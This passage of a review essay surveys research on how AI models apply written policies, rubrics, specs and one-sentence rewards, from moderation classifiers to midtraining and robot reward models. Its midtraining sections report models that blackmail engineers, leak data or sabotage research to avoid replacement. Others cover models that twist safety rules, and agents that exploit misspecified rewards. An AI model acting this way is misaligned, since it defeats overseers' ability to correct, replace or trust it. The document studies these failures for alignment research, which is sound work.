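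This is less worrying than it sounds, because many of Bluesky's rules concern matters such as copyright, impersonation and ban evasion, which would seldom arise in posts labelled for nudity or rudeness. The quotations are also weak evidence of how a model decided, because it supplied them afterwards. Meta's team found that its models increasingly wrote explanations to fit the verdict instead of reasoning towards it.

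Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave the same label, and when they did, they cited much the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82. When they gave different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, Gemma labeled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the rule that allows provocative political opinion. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions.

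Both models had found a relevant rule, so wording either rule more clearly might not have helped. The policy didn't specify which rule prevails. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often couldn't agree on the better verdict (kappa 0.27). When the choice was between rude and safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. These posts look like Hart's doubtful cases at the border of a rule.

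Long policies cause a different problem. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for applying supplied policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% when given a whole policy and 52.4% when given the rules one at a time. GPT-5.5 scored about the same both ways, with 54.2% and 55.5%. The gpt-oss-safeguard model could apply many of the rules separately but struggled to combine them, so a forum that uses a small model like this one may do better asking it several short questions than giving it one long policy.

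### Safety models that keep to their own idea of harm

Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta had fine-tuned to detect harmful content using its own list of harms, alongside Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was based on. On the random posts, Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.14 with Meta's list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Even with that policy, Llama Guard often classed targeted insults as safe, although the policy plainly describes them as rude. Fine-tuning on one set of categories seems to have made the model worse at applying another.

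*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety model designed to accept any policy and reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test of that ability. On random Bluesky posts, the model caught 23 of the 24 unsafe ones but flagged about 340 posts in total, for an F1 of 13%. The set-up may partly explain the false alarms. The researchers asked the model ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as unsafe if any answer was yes. If each question produces a false alarm on 4% of safe posts, and the errors are independent, the ten questions together would wrongly flag 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about a third, of safe posts. So although splitting a policy into separate questions can help a small model apply it, it can also send moderators many harmless posts.

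A more direct test is to delete the rule that a piece of content breaks and check whether the model changes its verdict to "safe", as it should if it follows the text. In *LPG* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of such cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised model, did so in only 36%, but accuracy alone would not have shown this weakness, because on the full policy it was more accurate than Qwen3-4B with or without reasoning.

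*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses "steerability" to mean a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the policy changes. It hypothesizes that safety training gives models such firm expectations about severe harms that a stated policy has little effect on their verdicts. One result from Mazzoni and Failla fits this hypothesis. When they replaced the names of Facebook's policies with arbitrary codes in the past decisions, Jev's accuracy at separating violations from acceptable sentences rose from 78% to 83%. The names may have led Jev to apply notions of hate speech that differed from Facebook's. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory policies, which were meant to stop it from relying on such preconceptions.

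### A scorer given a new rubric

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, July 2026) studies a similar problem in essay marking, where a model trained to score essays under some rubrics has to apply another. It uses 500 argumentative essays by American school students. Human raters had scored each essay from 0 to 4 under six rubrics, two for each of three skills. One rubric concerns how well the student answers counterarguments.

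The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the four rubrics for two of the skills and tested it on the two rubrics for the third. They repeated this so that each skill was the test skill once. The F1 scores below are averages over the five possible marks.

| Model | F1 under the new rubrics |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, without training | 0.22 |
| Trained on other essays under the old rubrics | 0.35 |
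| The same, plus human scores for the test essays under the old rubrics | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, without training | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, without training | 0.45 |

Labels made under the old rubrics clearly helped the model apply the new ones. Some of the gain probably came from learning how often raters give each mark, since the untrained model had given nearly every essay one of a few common scores. Scores for the test essays themselves helped further, even though those scores were for other qualities. A school that adds a rubric therefore needn't discard its old labels, and a forum that has labelled comments for threats may find those labels somewhat useful when it writes a rule about demeaning remarks.

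The training depended on the rubrics' descriptions of what earns each mark. Kumar and colleagues repeated it without them, using only each rubric's name and a one-line definition. Without a description, "effectively addresses counterarguments" is about as vague as "do not demean people". F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and agreement with the human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.35 to 0.01, or about chance.

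None of these models marked well. Even GPT-5 gave the same mark as the human raters only 53% of the time. The study also included no model trained on human scores under the new rubrics, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a school would lose by relying on the written rubrics.

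## Principles against demonstrations when the situation changes

The essay scorers had to apply an unfamiliar rubric to familiar essays. A forum more often keeps the same rule while its comments change, for instance when it opens a section on politics. A filter trained on old comments might handle the new ones better if it had also learned the principle behind the rule.

The best experiments on this question date from 2026 and concern general-purpose language models, mostly ones that act as agents. Most add a stage called midtraining between pretraining (learning to predict an enormous amount of text) and fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as blog posts and memos, about how the new model should behave, and the new model learns to predict them. These documents mainly discuss the wanted behaviour, whereas a demonstration is an example of it, usually a question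 with the answer the developers want.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how its general-purpose model should behave. They suspected that fine-tuning on demonstrations often fails in new situations because the demonstrations fit several principles equally well.

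Li and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem. The demonstrations were chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody could have these preferences because they value cheap and widely available things, value American culture, or simply like cream cheese. They wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

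The first copy then preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects came up in the cheese chats. Copies trained on the documents but not the chats showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations also had an effect. Similarly, in the Waterbirds experiment, changing the phrase while keeping the same images and labels produced a classifier of backgrounds.

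The documents had already described the general value, so the models only had to connect the remarks about cheese to it instead of discovering it from them. The forum is in a similar situation because its moderators can write down why they remove a remark.

### An agent that may lose its job

Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent. It can discover from the messages it handles that the company may replace it, and it has opportunities to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data. This situation is unfamiliar to the model because the demonstrations in training were single questions with single answers. In the test, the agent uses tools, has to notice the dilemma for itself, and must accept its own replacement to behave well.

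The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence.

| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
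| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model on answers in which it reasons its way to what the spec requires. This is a demanding comparison because such demonstrations show how to get from a principle to an action. Midtraining followed by demonstrations without reasoning still did better on both models. The documents alone and the demonstrations alone both did much worse than the combination.

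The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer if they did. These figures are rough because they come from a single training run for each condition.

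The advantage disappeared for one model, Qwen3, at the top of that range. With enough reasoned demonstrations, it came close to zero harmful behaviour whether or not it had trained on the documents. The test may have become too easy to separate the methods. Midtraining may also add little to a model that gets a lot of reasoning training afterwards, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

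OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on values and judgement. A model that has learned why a rule exists may apply it correctly in cases its author didn't foresee. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules might leave fewer gaps.

Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second, so length alone couldn't explain a difference between the two. All three specs produced the same amount of training data.

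Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The difference between them was clearest in how the models justified their actions. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted a safety rule so that it seemed to permit or even require a harmful act.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
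| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The gap between reasons and subrules is large for Qwen2.5 and too small to mean much for Qwen3. The gap fits Hart's point that further rules also consist of general words, which can still be read in a convenient way. A reason rules out some of those readings because it shows what the rule is for.

This result may not apply to the forum, because a comment filter has no motive to twist a rule, unlike an agent that wants to avoid replacement. Explaining that the rule exists so that newcomers don't have to prove they belong might still help an interpreter with insults nobody foresaw, but this experiment didn't test that.

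### Training on near copies of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses the same kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in training, because nearly all the safety data had been chats without tools. That was enough while people mostly used the models to chat. In an unfamiliar setting, a model seems to fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often.

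Researchers tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on demonstrations of the right action in situations very similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical. Training on these reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

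The researchers then changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the answers, they added an instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules, and they deleted it before training. The assistant still declined to do anything unethical, but its answers now discussed its ethical obligations, whereas the earlier ones had often passed over the opportunity without comment. These reasons appeared in the visible answer because the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning for this data. Training on the new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

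| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near copies, answers with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The data in the last row looks quite different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to name a figure, because that decision belongs to the people who run the grid. Training on three million tokens of such advice gave test results as good as training on about 85 million tokens of near copies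 of the test.

Training on the advice did better than training on near copies of the test in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on near copies, almost never resorts to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer kinds of training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A forum would have a similar problem if it retrained its filter on the fifty comments the filter had got wrong. The filter would then pass a test on those comments, but the moderators would know less than before about how it handles the rest.

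Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think, which suggests that they had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

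Even superficial variety in the training data helped. When the team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to its harmlessness training, the models improved faster on the agent tests, even though none of the training tasks required a tool. The gain was small, but the team had added no new principles. Part of what looks like a failure to learn values may therefore be a failure to recognise that familiar values apply in a new format.

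### The step that rewrites each answer

The advice data consists entirely of demonstrations, with the principles applied one answer at a time, so its success does not show that principles work better than demonstrations.

Claude creates each example from part of the constitution, first inventing a situation in which somebody needs advice. It drafts the user's question, revises it, and writes a first answer with instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. Skipping the question's revision raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a change within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, hardly better than the 22% without any of this data.

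The rewrite is case-by-case feedback from a machine, as in Constitutional AI. An editor who checks every answer against the text and corrects it gives far more detailed guidance than an annotator who marks answers as good or bad. The experiment supports the claim that people can write general principles and skip the individual cases, but not the stronger claim that neither people nor machines have to go through them.

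Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal June 2026 update on training Gemini 3 Flash in much the same way, also recommends reserving the best model for critique and rewriting when the budget is limited. This advice is based on the team's impression, since they didn't test each step separately. For the forum, it would mean having a strong interpreter check every synthetic comment and its verdict against the policy before a student model trains on them.

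Checking examples one at a time can still miss a fault in the collection. The same team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated chats where it did. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Each chat was sensible by itself, but the set contained too few requests that needed no clarification. The researchers later had a language model read batches of examples and list recurring patterns, then counted how common each pattern was. A forum that did this might find that all its synthetic insults mention women.

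### Documents that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) containing fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses a good action over a harmful one. They trained a second copy on as many documents in which the AI makes the harmful choice, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. None received safety training, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the documents.

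On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copy trained on good AIs did best, the copy trained on neither good nor bad AIs came second, and the copy trained on bad AIs did worst. On most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on bad AIs scored highest on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

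OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents might make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave. Further reinforcement learning affected scores on unfamiliar tests more than the documents did.

The results for Gemini fall in between. Google DeepMind used four tests unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, it can meet its performance targets by breaking a constraint. Demonstrations improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining improved them on most, often adding to the gains from demonstrations. But the team spent weeks getting midtraining to work. Its early midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

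Anthropic has since sounded less confident. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general remark is hard to compare with particular percentages. It still deserves some weight, because by then Anthropic had been using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, and Lindsey's team has been investigating cases in which Claude misbehaved.

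### When a few demonstrations contradict the principle

In the successful experiments, the demonstrations agreed with the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few demonstrations disagree with them. In the paper's invented world, a model assigns trading crews to voyages. It can either follow a written Charter, which ignores cost and favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, or choose the cheapest crew.

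The researchers trained models on either documents about the Charter or unrelated text, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both rules selected the same crew. They tested the models on cases where the rules selected different crews. They also repeated the training after replacing 164 demonstrations (2%) with ones in which the assistant violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew.

| Share of choices that followed the Charter | Unrelated text | Charter documents | Charter documents, 2% contrary demonstrations |
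|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) | 37% | 90% | 13% |

The test cases for the smallest model came from an earlier, slightly different draw. For the three larger models, the documents determined which of two rules the models followed when the demonstrations fit both, as in the cheese experiment. Contrary demonstrations eliminated that effect. Demonstrations that followed the Charter also weakened the effect of documents about maximising profit, though by less. GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents, and 46% of the time when 2% of the demonstrations followed the Charter.

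A learner that relies on its demonstrations should abandon the Charter, because the rule "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 of them and the Charter fits only 8,028. This is a problem only for developers who hope that a principle will protect a model from errors in its demonstrations. Mixed errors also did damage. Most of the benefit of the documents disappeared when 10% of the demonstrations favoured the Charter over the cheapest crew and another 10% did the opposite. Labels from crowdworkers who disagree about hate speech would probably contain conflicts of both kinds.

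After the contrary demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air's answers in conversation still favoured following rules over making a profit, but its crew assignments didn't. Its knowledge of the Charter's clauses was also about the same as before, so talking to the model wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Baines and colleagues also examined rules that the documents describe but no demonstration shows. Every demonstration in this experiment followed the seven-clause Charter, but only five of the clauses ever decided the outcome. Models learned those five almost perfectly, even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents discussed those two clauses without giving worked examples of them.

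A second experiment used an imaginary version of the programming language Python with strange rules, such as writing "AND" in capitals. Fine-tuning on code that showed some of the rules made the models worse at following the rest. Without demonstrations, written rules evidently had only a weak influence, which training on other rules could reduce.

The training method also mattered. When Gemma 4 26B learned from ambiguous cases by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and without reasoning first, the Charter documents made a difference of only about 8 percentage points. The models may have learned to compare prices because that is easier than applying seven clauses, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. When the model could reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

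Most of these figures come from single training runs in one artificial world. Baines and colleagues used published methods, and they expect that the leading companies have better ones.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Effect of the documents in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec | Demonstrations that follow the spec | Large in combination with the demonstrations |
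| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | General chat data, and in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large for blackmail, and lasting |
| OpenAI | Fictional scenarios with a good or harmful choice | Reasoning training, no safety training | Little or none on most tests |
| Google DeepMind | Descriptions of a Gemini with the wanted traits | Chat demonstrations of the traits | Positive on most tests |
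| Baines and colleagues | Discussions and examples of a Charter | Demonstrations that were ambiguous, contrary or incomplete | Large if ambiguous, otherwise weak |

The lack of matching demonstrations explains part of OpenAI's result. OpenAI's models resemble the ones that Li and colleagues trained on documents alone, which also did much worse than the ones trained on both documents and demonstrations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models trained only on general chat data after the documents still blackmailed far less often.

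The kind of document may also matter. Discussions of a constitution describe what the model itself should be like, while the scenarios in OpenAI's documents are about other AIs, with names like Astra and Quill. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own spec among the variants it didn't try. Both kinds of document give reasons, since the fictional scenarios also explained why the AI avoided the alternative. Fiction can work too. Kutasov and colleagues got a clear improvement from just 14 million tokens of stories, though their stories showed an AI that lives by a whole constitution, which is richer than a choice between two actions.

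Reinforcement learning is probably the most important difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through training that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's models trained on mathematics and code, where the reward depended only on getting the task right. The experiments with the Charter suggest the same explanation. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

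The conflict is also narrower than it first appears. In OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on good AIs did behave better than the copy trained on bad ones. The largest reported successes of midtraining come from such scenarios, in which an agent faces replacement or a conflict with its goal, while the null results come mostly from other tests, such as cheating on code. Both are therefore compatible with Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts. A principle taught through documents seems to carry over to some new situations and not others, and nobody can yet predict which.

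### What may not carry over to a small filter

Gemma 3 4B is the smallest model in these experiments, and documents about the Charter had almost no effect on it, whether it trained on 1 million tokens of them or 50 million. It did learn from demonstrations. When the demonstrations always followed the Charter in cases where a different crew was cheapest, the model followed it in about 95% of test cases. Size can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B is only twice as large and picked up values from documents about cheese. The Charter is also more complicated than a preference for affordable things. But many narrow models are far smaller than either of these. The students that learned to detect sexism had at most 125 million parameters, and there is little reason to expect midtraining to teach a model of that size a principle it can apply to new cases.

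For such a model, the moderators would do better to have the teacher write example comments about politics, hiking or cooking as well as bicycles, so that the examples illustrate the principle. How well this works depends on whether the teacher anticipates the new kinds of comment.

Teaching by reasons is harder to transfer to a filter that returns only "remove" or "keep", because its output doesn't include reasons. The moderators could have it write a sentence of explanation before each verdict, though this would slow it down. It is uncertain whether that would bring the improvement seen in Claude. Claude's explanations drew on a great deal of prior knowledge about ethics, and a small student model might learn only to imitate their style.

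A somewhat larger filter can read the policy each time it makes a decision. Baines and colleagues tried several reminders on versions of Gemma 3 27B that had already been trained on the Charter documents. Telling the models to act as a dispatcher, or to follow the Charter by name, made no significant difference. Including the complete rules in the prompt did make the models follow them more often, even after training on 190 million tokens of documents. If the moderators can run a filter that reads their policy, they probably shouldn't rely on training alone to teach it the rules.

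## Training agents on a reward stated in one sentence

A filter that misapplies the policy does harm only when somebody posts the kind of comment it gets wrong, and it has no influence over what members write. When an agent learns from rewards, its own actions produce the cases that the interpreter scores. Training makes the agent repeat whatever scored well, so if the interpreter gives high scores to behavior nobody wanted, the agent may find that behavior and do it more often.

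Researchers have trained agents with very little human guidance, often a single sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", which a vision-language model turns into a reward. Most of these sentences describe simple physical goals and involve values far less than a rule about demeaning remarks does, so disagreement about values can't explain the failures.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

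Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid in this way. At each step, the simulator draws the robot's current state as an image. CLIP, the model that located the birds in the Waterbirds experiment, converts the image into a list of numbers, s, and the sentence into another list, g. CLIP's training made the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

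R = (g · s) / (|g| × |s|)

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's policy, its rule for choosing movements, to maximize this reward. Nobody writes a formula for kneeling or judges individual movements.

The image also contains things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor, and they affect the similarity too. To reduce their influence, the researchers can add a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot", which CLIP converts into a list b. The direction from b to g represents the change that kneeling makes. With all the lists scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

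R = 1 − ½ × |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

where p is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. If α is 0, this reduces to the cosine. If α is 1, the reward ignores everything in the image that doesn't lie along the line. Intermediate values mostly worked best, probably because the line leaves out some relevant information as well.

The main humanoid experiments used no baseline sentence. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and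 that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

The researchers used the CLIP reward to choose which version of each agent to judge, so for five poses the highest-scoring behaviour was also what people wanted. But this depended on adapting the simulator's colours and camera position to suit CLIP. With the original settings, the robot succeeded at kneeling only 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

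Model size mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel every time with the largest of four CLIP models and never with the other three. The models' agreement with human labels improved steadily with size, so a developer could not have used it to predict the size at which training would start to work.

### Comparing pictures and checking steps

Similarity to a sentence has since proved a poor reward for teaching agents to handle objects. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on seven simulated tasks, and agents trained with it solved only the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. Their own method uses a vision-language model to judge which of two images comes closer to the stated goal. These comparisons replace human preference labels, much as a language model's comparisons did in Constitutional AI.

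The agent first acts and stores images of the results. The vision-language model receives random pairs of these images and describes how well each achieves the goal, then picks the better one or reports no difference. A separate reward model learns to give each image a score r that makes the picks probable:

P(second image is better) = e<sup>r₂</sup> / (e<sup>r₁</sup> + e<sup>r₂</sup>)

If the first image scores 1 and the second scores 2, the second has a 73% chance of being picked. The agent trains on the scores and produces new images, and the cycle repeats.

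The method beat every alternative that used only a description and images, including one that asked the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1. On the drawer-opening task, most of those scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. On six of the seven tasks, all except folding a cloth, the vision-language model's comparisons worked as well as ones computed from the true reward. They worked better on a task where the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, perhaps because the hand-written reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. The vision-language model made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress. The researchers also made the robot arm invisible in three of the tasks to help the model.

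*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) removed the need for that help and reduced the effect of wrong verdicts. It keeps up to ten images that might show the completed task and rates them the way chess players are rated, so one mistaken comparison changes a rating only a little. The agent's reward is its closeness to the top-rated image, as measured by a network trained on unlabelled images. Across seven tasks, the agents succeeded about 95% of the time, almost as often as agents trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues' method reached about 45% when limited to the same number of queries.

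Seven fairly simple tasks are a narrow test. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, compared rewards on 75 simulated tasks, with agents that started from scratch. Five recent vision-language reward models that estimate overall progress or success led to average success rates between 4% and 12%. The benchmarks' own hand-written rewards led to 67%. (The comparison included neither of the two methods based on comparing images.)

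The researchers' own system reached 49% by giving a vision-language model an easier question, which is whether the current step of the task is complete. GPT-5.5 divides the task into steps and writes a reward formula for each, and the smaller vision-language model judges from camera images when a step is done. The formulas use exact positions from the simulator, which the progress models didn't have access to, so some of the gap comes from better information. On tasks with cloth and liquids, checking steps by image even worked better than using position rules, since it is hard to write a rule for when a cloth is folded.

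### When the score and the goal part

A low success rate is at least easy to notice. Reward misspecification, in which the reward itself differs from what people want, can be harder to see. (In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward can be correct, as it was for the agent that ran past the coin.)

Suppose a bicycle workshop trains a robot to polish wheel rims and states the reward as "a clean, shiny rim". Each minute of polishing adds 10 points to the score but also wears down the metal that the brake pads press on, and a camera can't see this wear. After m minutes, the score is 10m, but suppose the true value is 10m − m².

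| Minutes of polishing | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The workshop's mechanics never polish a rim for more than four minutes. Up to that limit, the score and the true value rank every pair of wheels in the same order, so testing the reward on the mechanics' wheels would reveal no problem. A robot allowed ten minutes per wheel would learn to use all ten and ruin the rim. But if its training had stopped when it was polishing for five minutes, the reward would have looked perfect.

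The best-known evidence against reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true one falls, covers only a limited amount of training. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android phone. CLIP compared each image with the goal sentence and with sentences for other goals, and the agent received a reward of 1 if the goal sentence matched well enough relative to the others. The true reward rose along with CLIP's, although a consistent gap remained between them. The researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". The all-or-nothing reward may also have helped, because it gave the agent no reason to push the similarity beyond the threshold.

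An all-or-nothing reward can still fail badly if the model that interprets the instruction gives it too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, gave a vision-language model a plain instruction for a task in which a robot arm must fit a nut. The model often gave the reward before the task was complete. During training, the agent earned more and more reward but never completed the task.

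The researchers then had a second model rewrite the instruction, using a few demonstrations in which a person or the simulator had marked when the task was complete. In a can-placing task, using three demonstrations reduced false reports of success from 26% to zero on the demonstration clips, though the model now missed 31% of real successes. The researchers had deliberately given false reports far more weight than missed successes. On a real robot that puts a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-defined test of success.

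These results support combining a specification with a few labels, but rewriting the instructions can make them inaccurate. Some of the new instructions describe what the model seems to detect instead of what is there. For example, one calls a blue stick red. A person who reads such an instruction learns less about what the robot's owners want.

### Right and wrong drawers

An agent can also improve in some ways while getting worse in others. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of several, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran some of the trained policies on a real robot.

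| Reward | Middle drawer opened, simulation | Only wrong drawer opened, simulation | Middle drawer opened, real robot | Only wrong drawer opened, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

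The success rate alone would have made training on Robometer look like it was going well. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. A randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failure, but only a 54% chance of outscoring an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to distinguish from successes.

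If training maximises the reward but also penalises the agent for moving away from its original behaviour, the best policy changes the frequency of each behaviour according to a simple rule:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Before fine-tuning, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and, working back from the overall average, other failures about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Those figures are close to what happened. A wrong behaviour doesn't have to score higher than the right one to become more common, as long as it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces.

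Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. Developers run the original policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of the wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts that the wrong-object ones would replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check predicted trouble, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no trouble, and that share fell to zero.

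Their fix, in the last row of the table, needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and redraws the images, and Robometer scores the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing. This works only when training takes place in a simulator, and only for errors that involve moving the wrong object, so it would not help with the polished rim.

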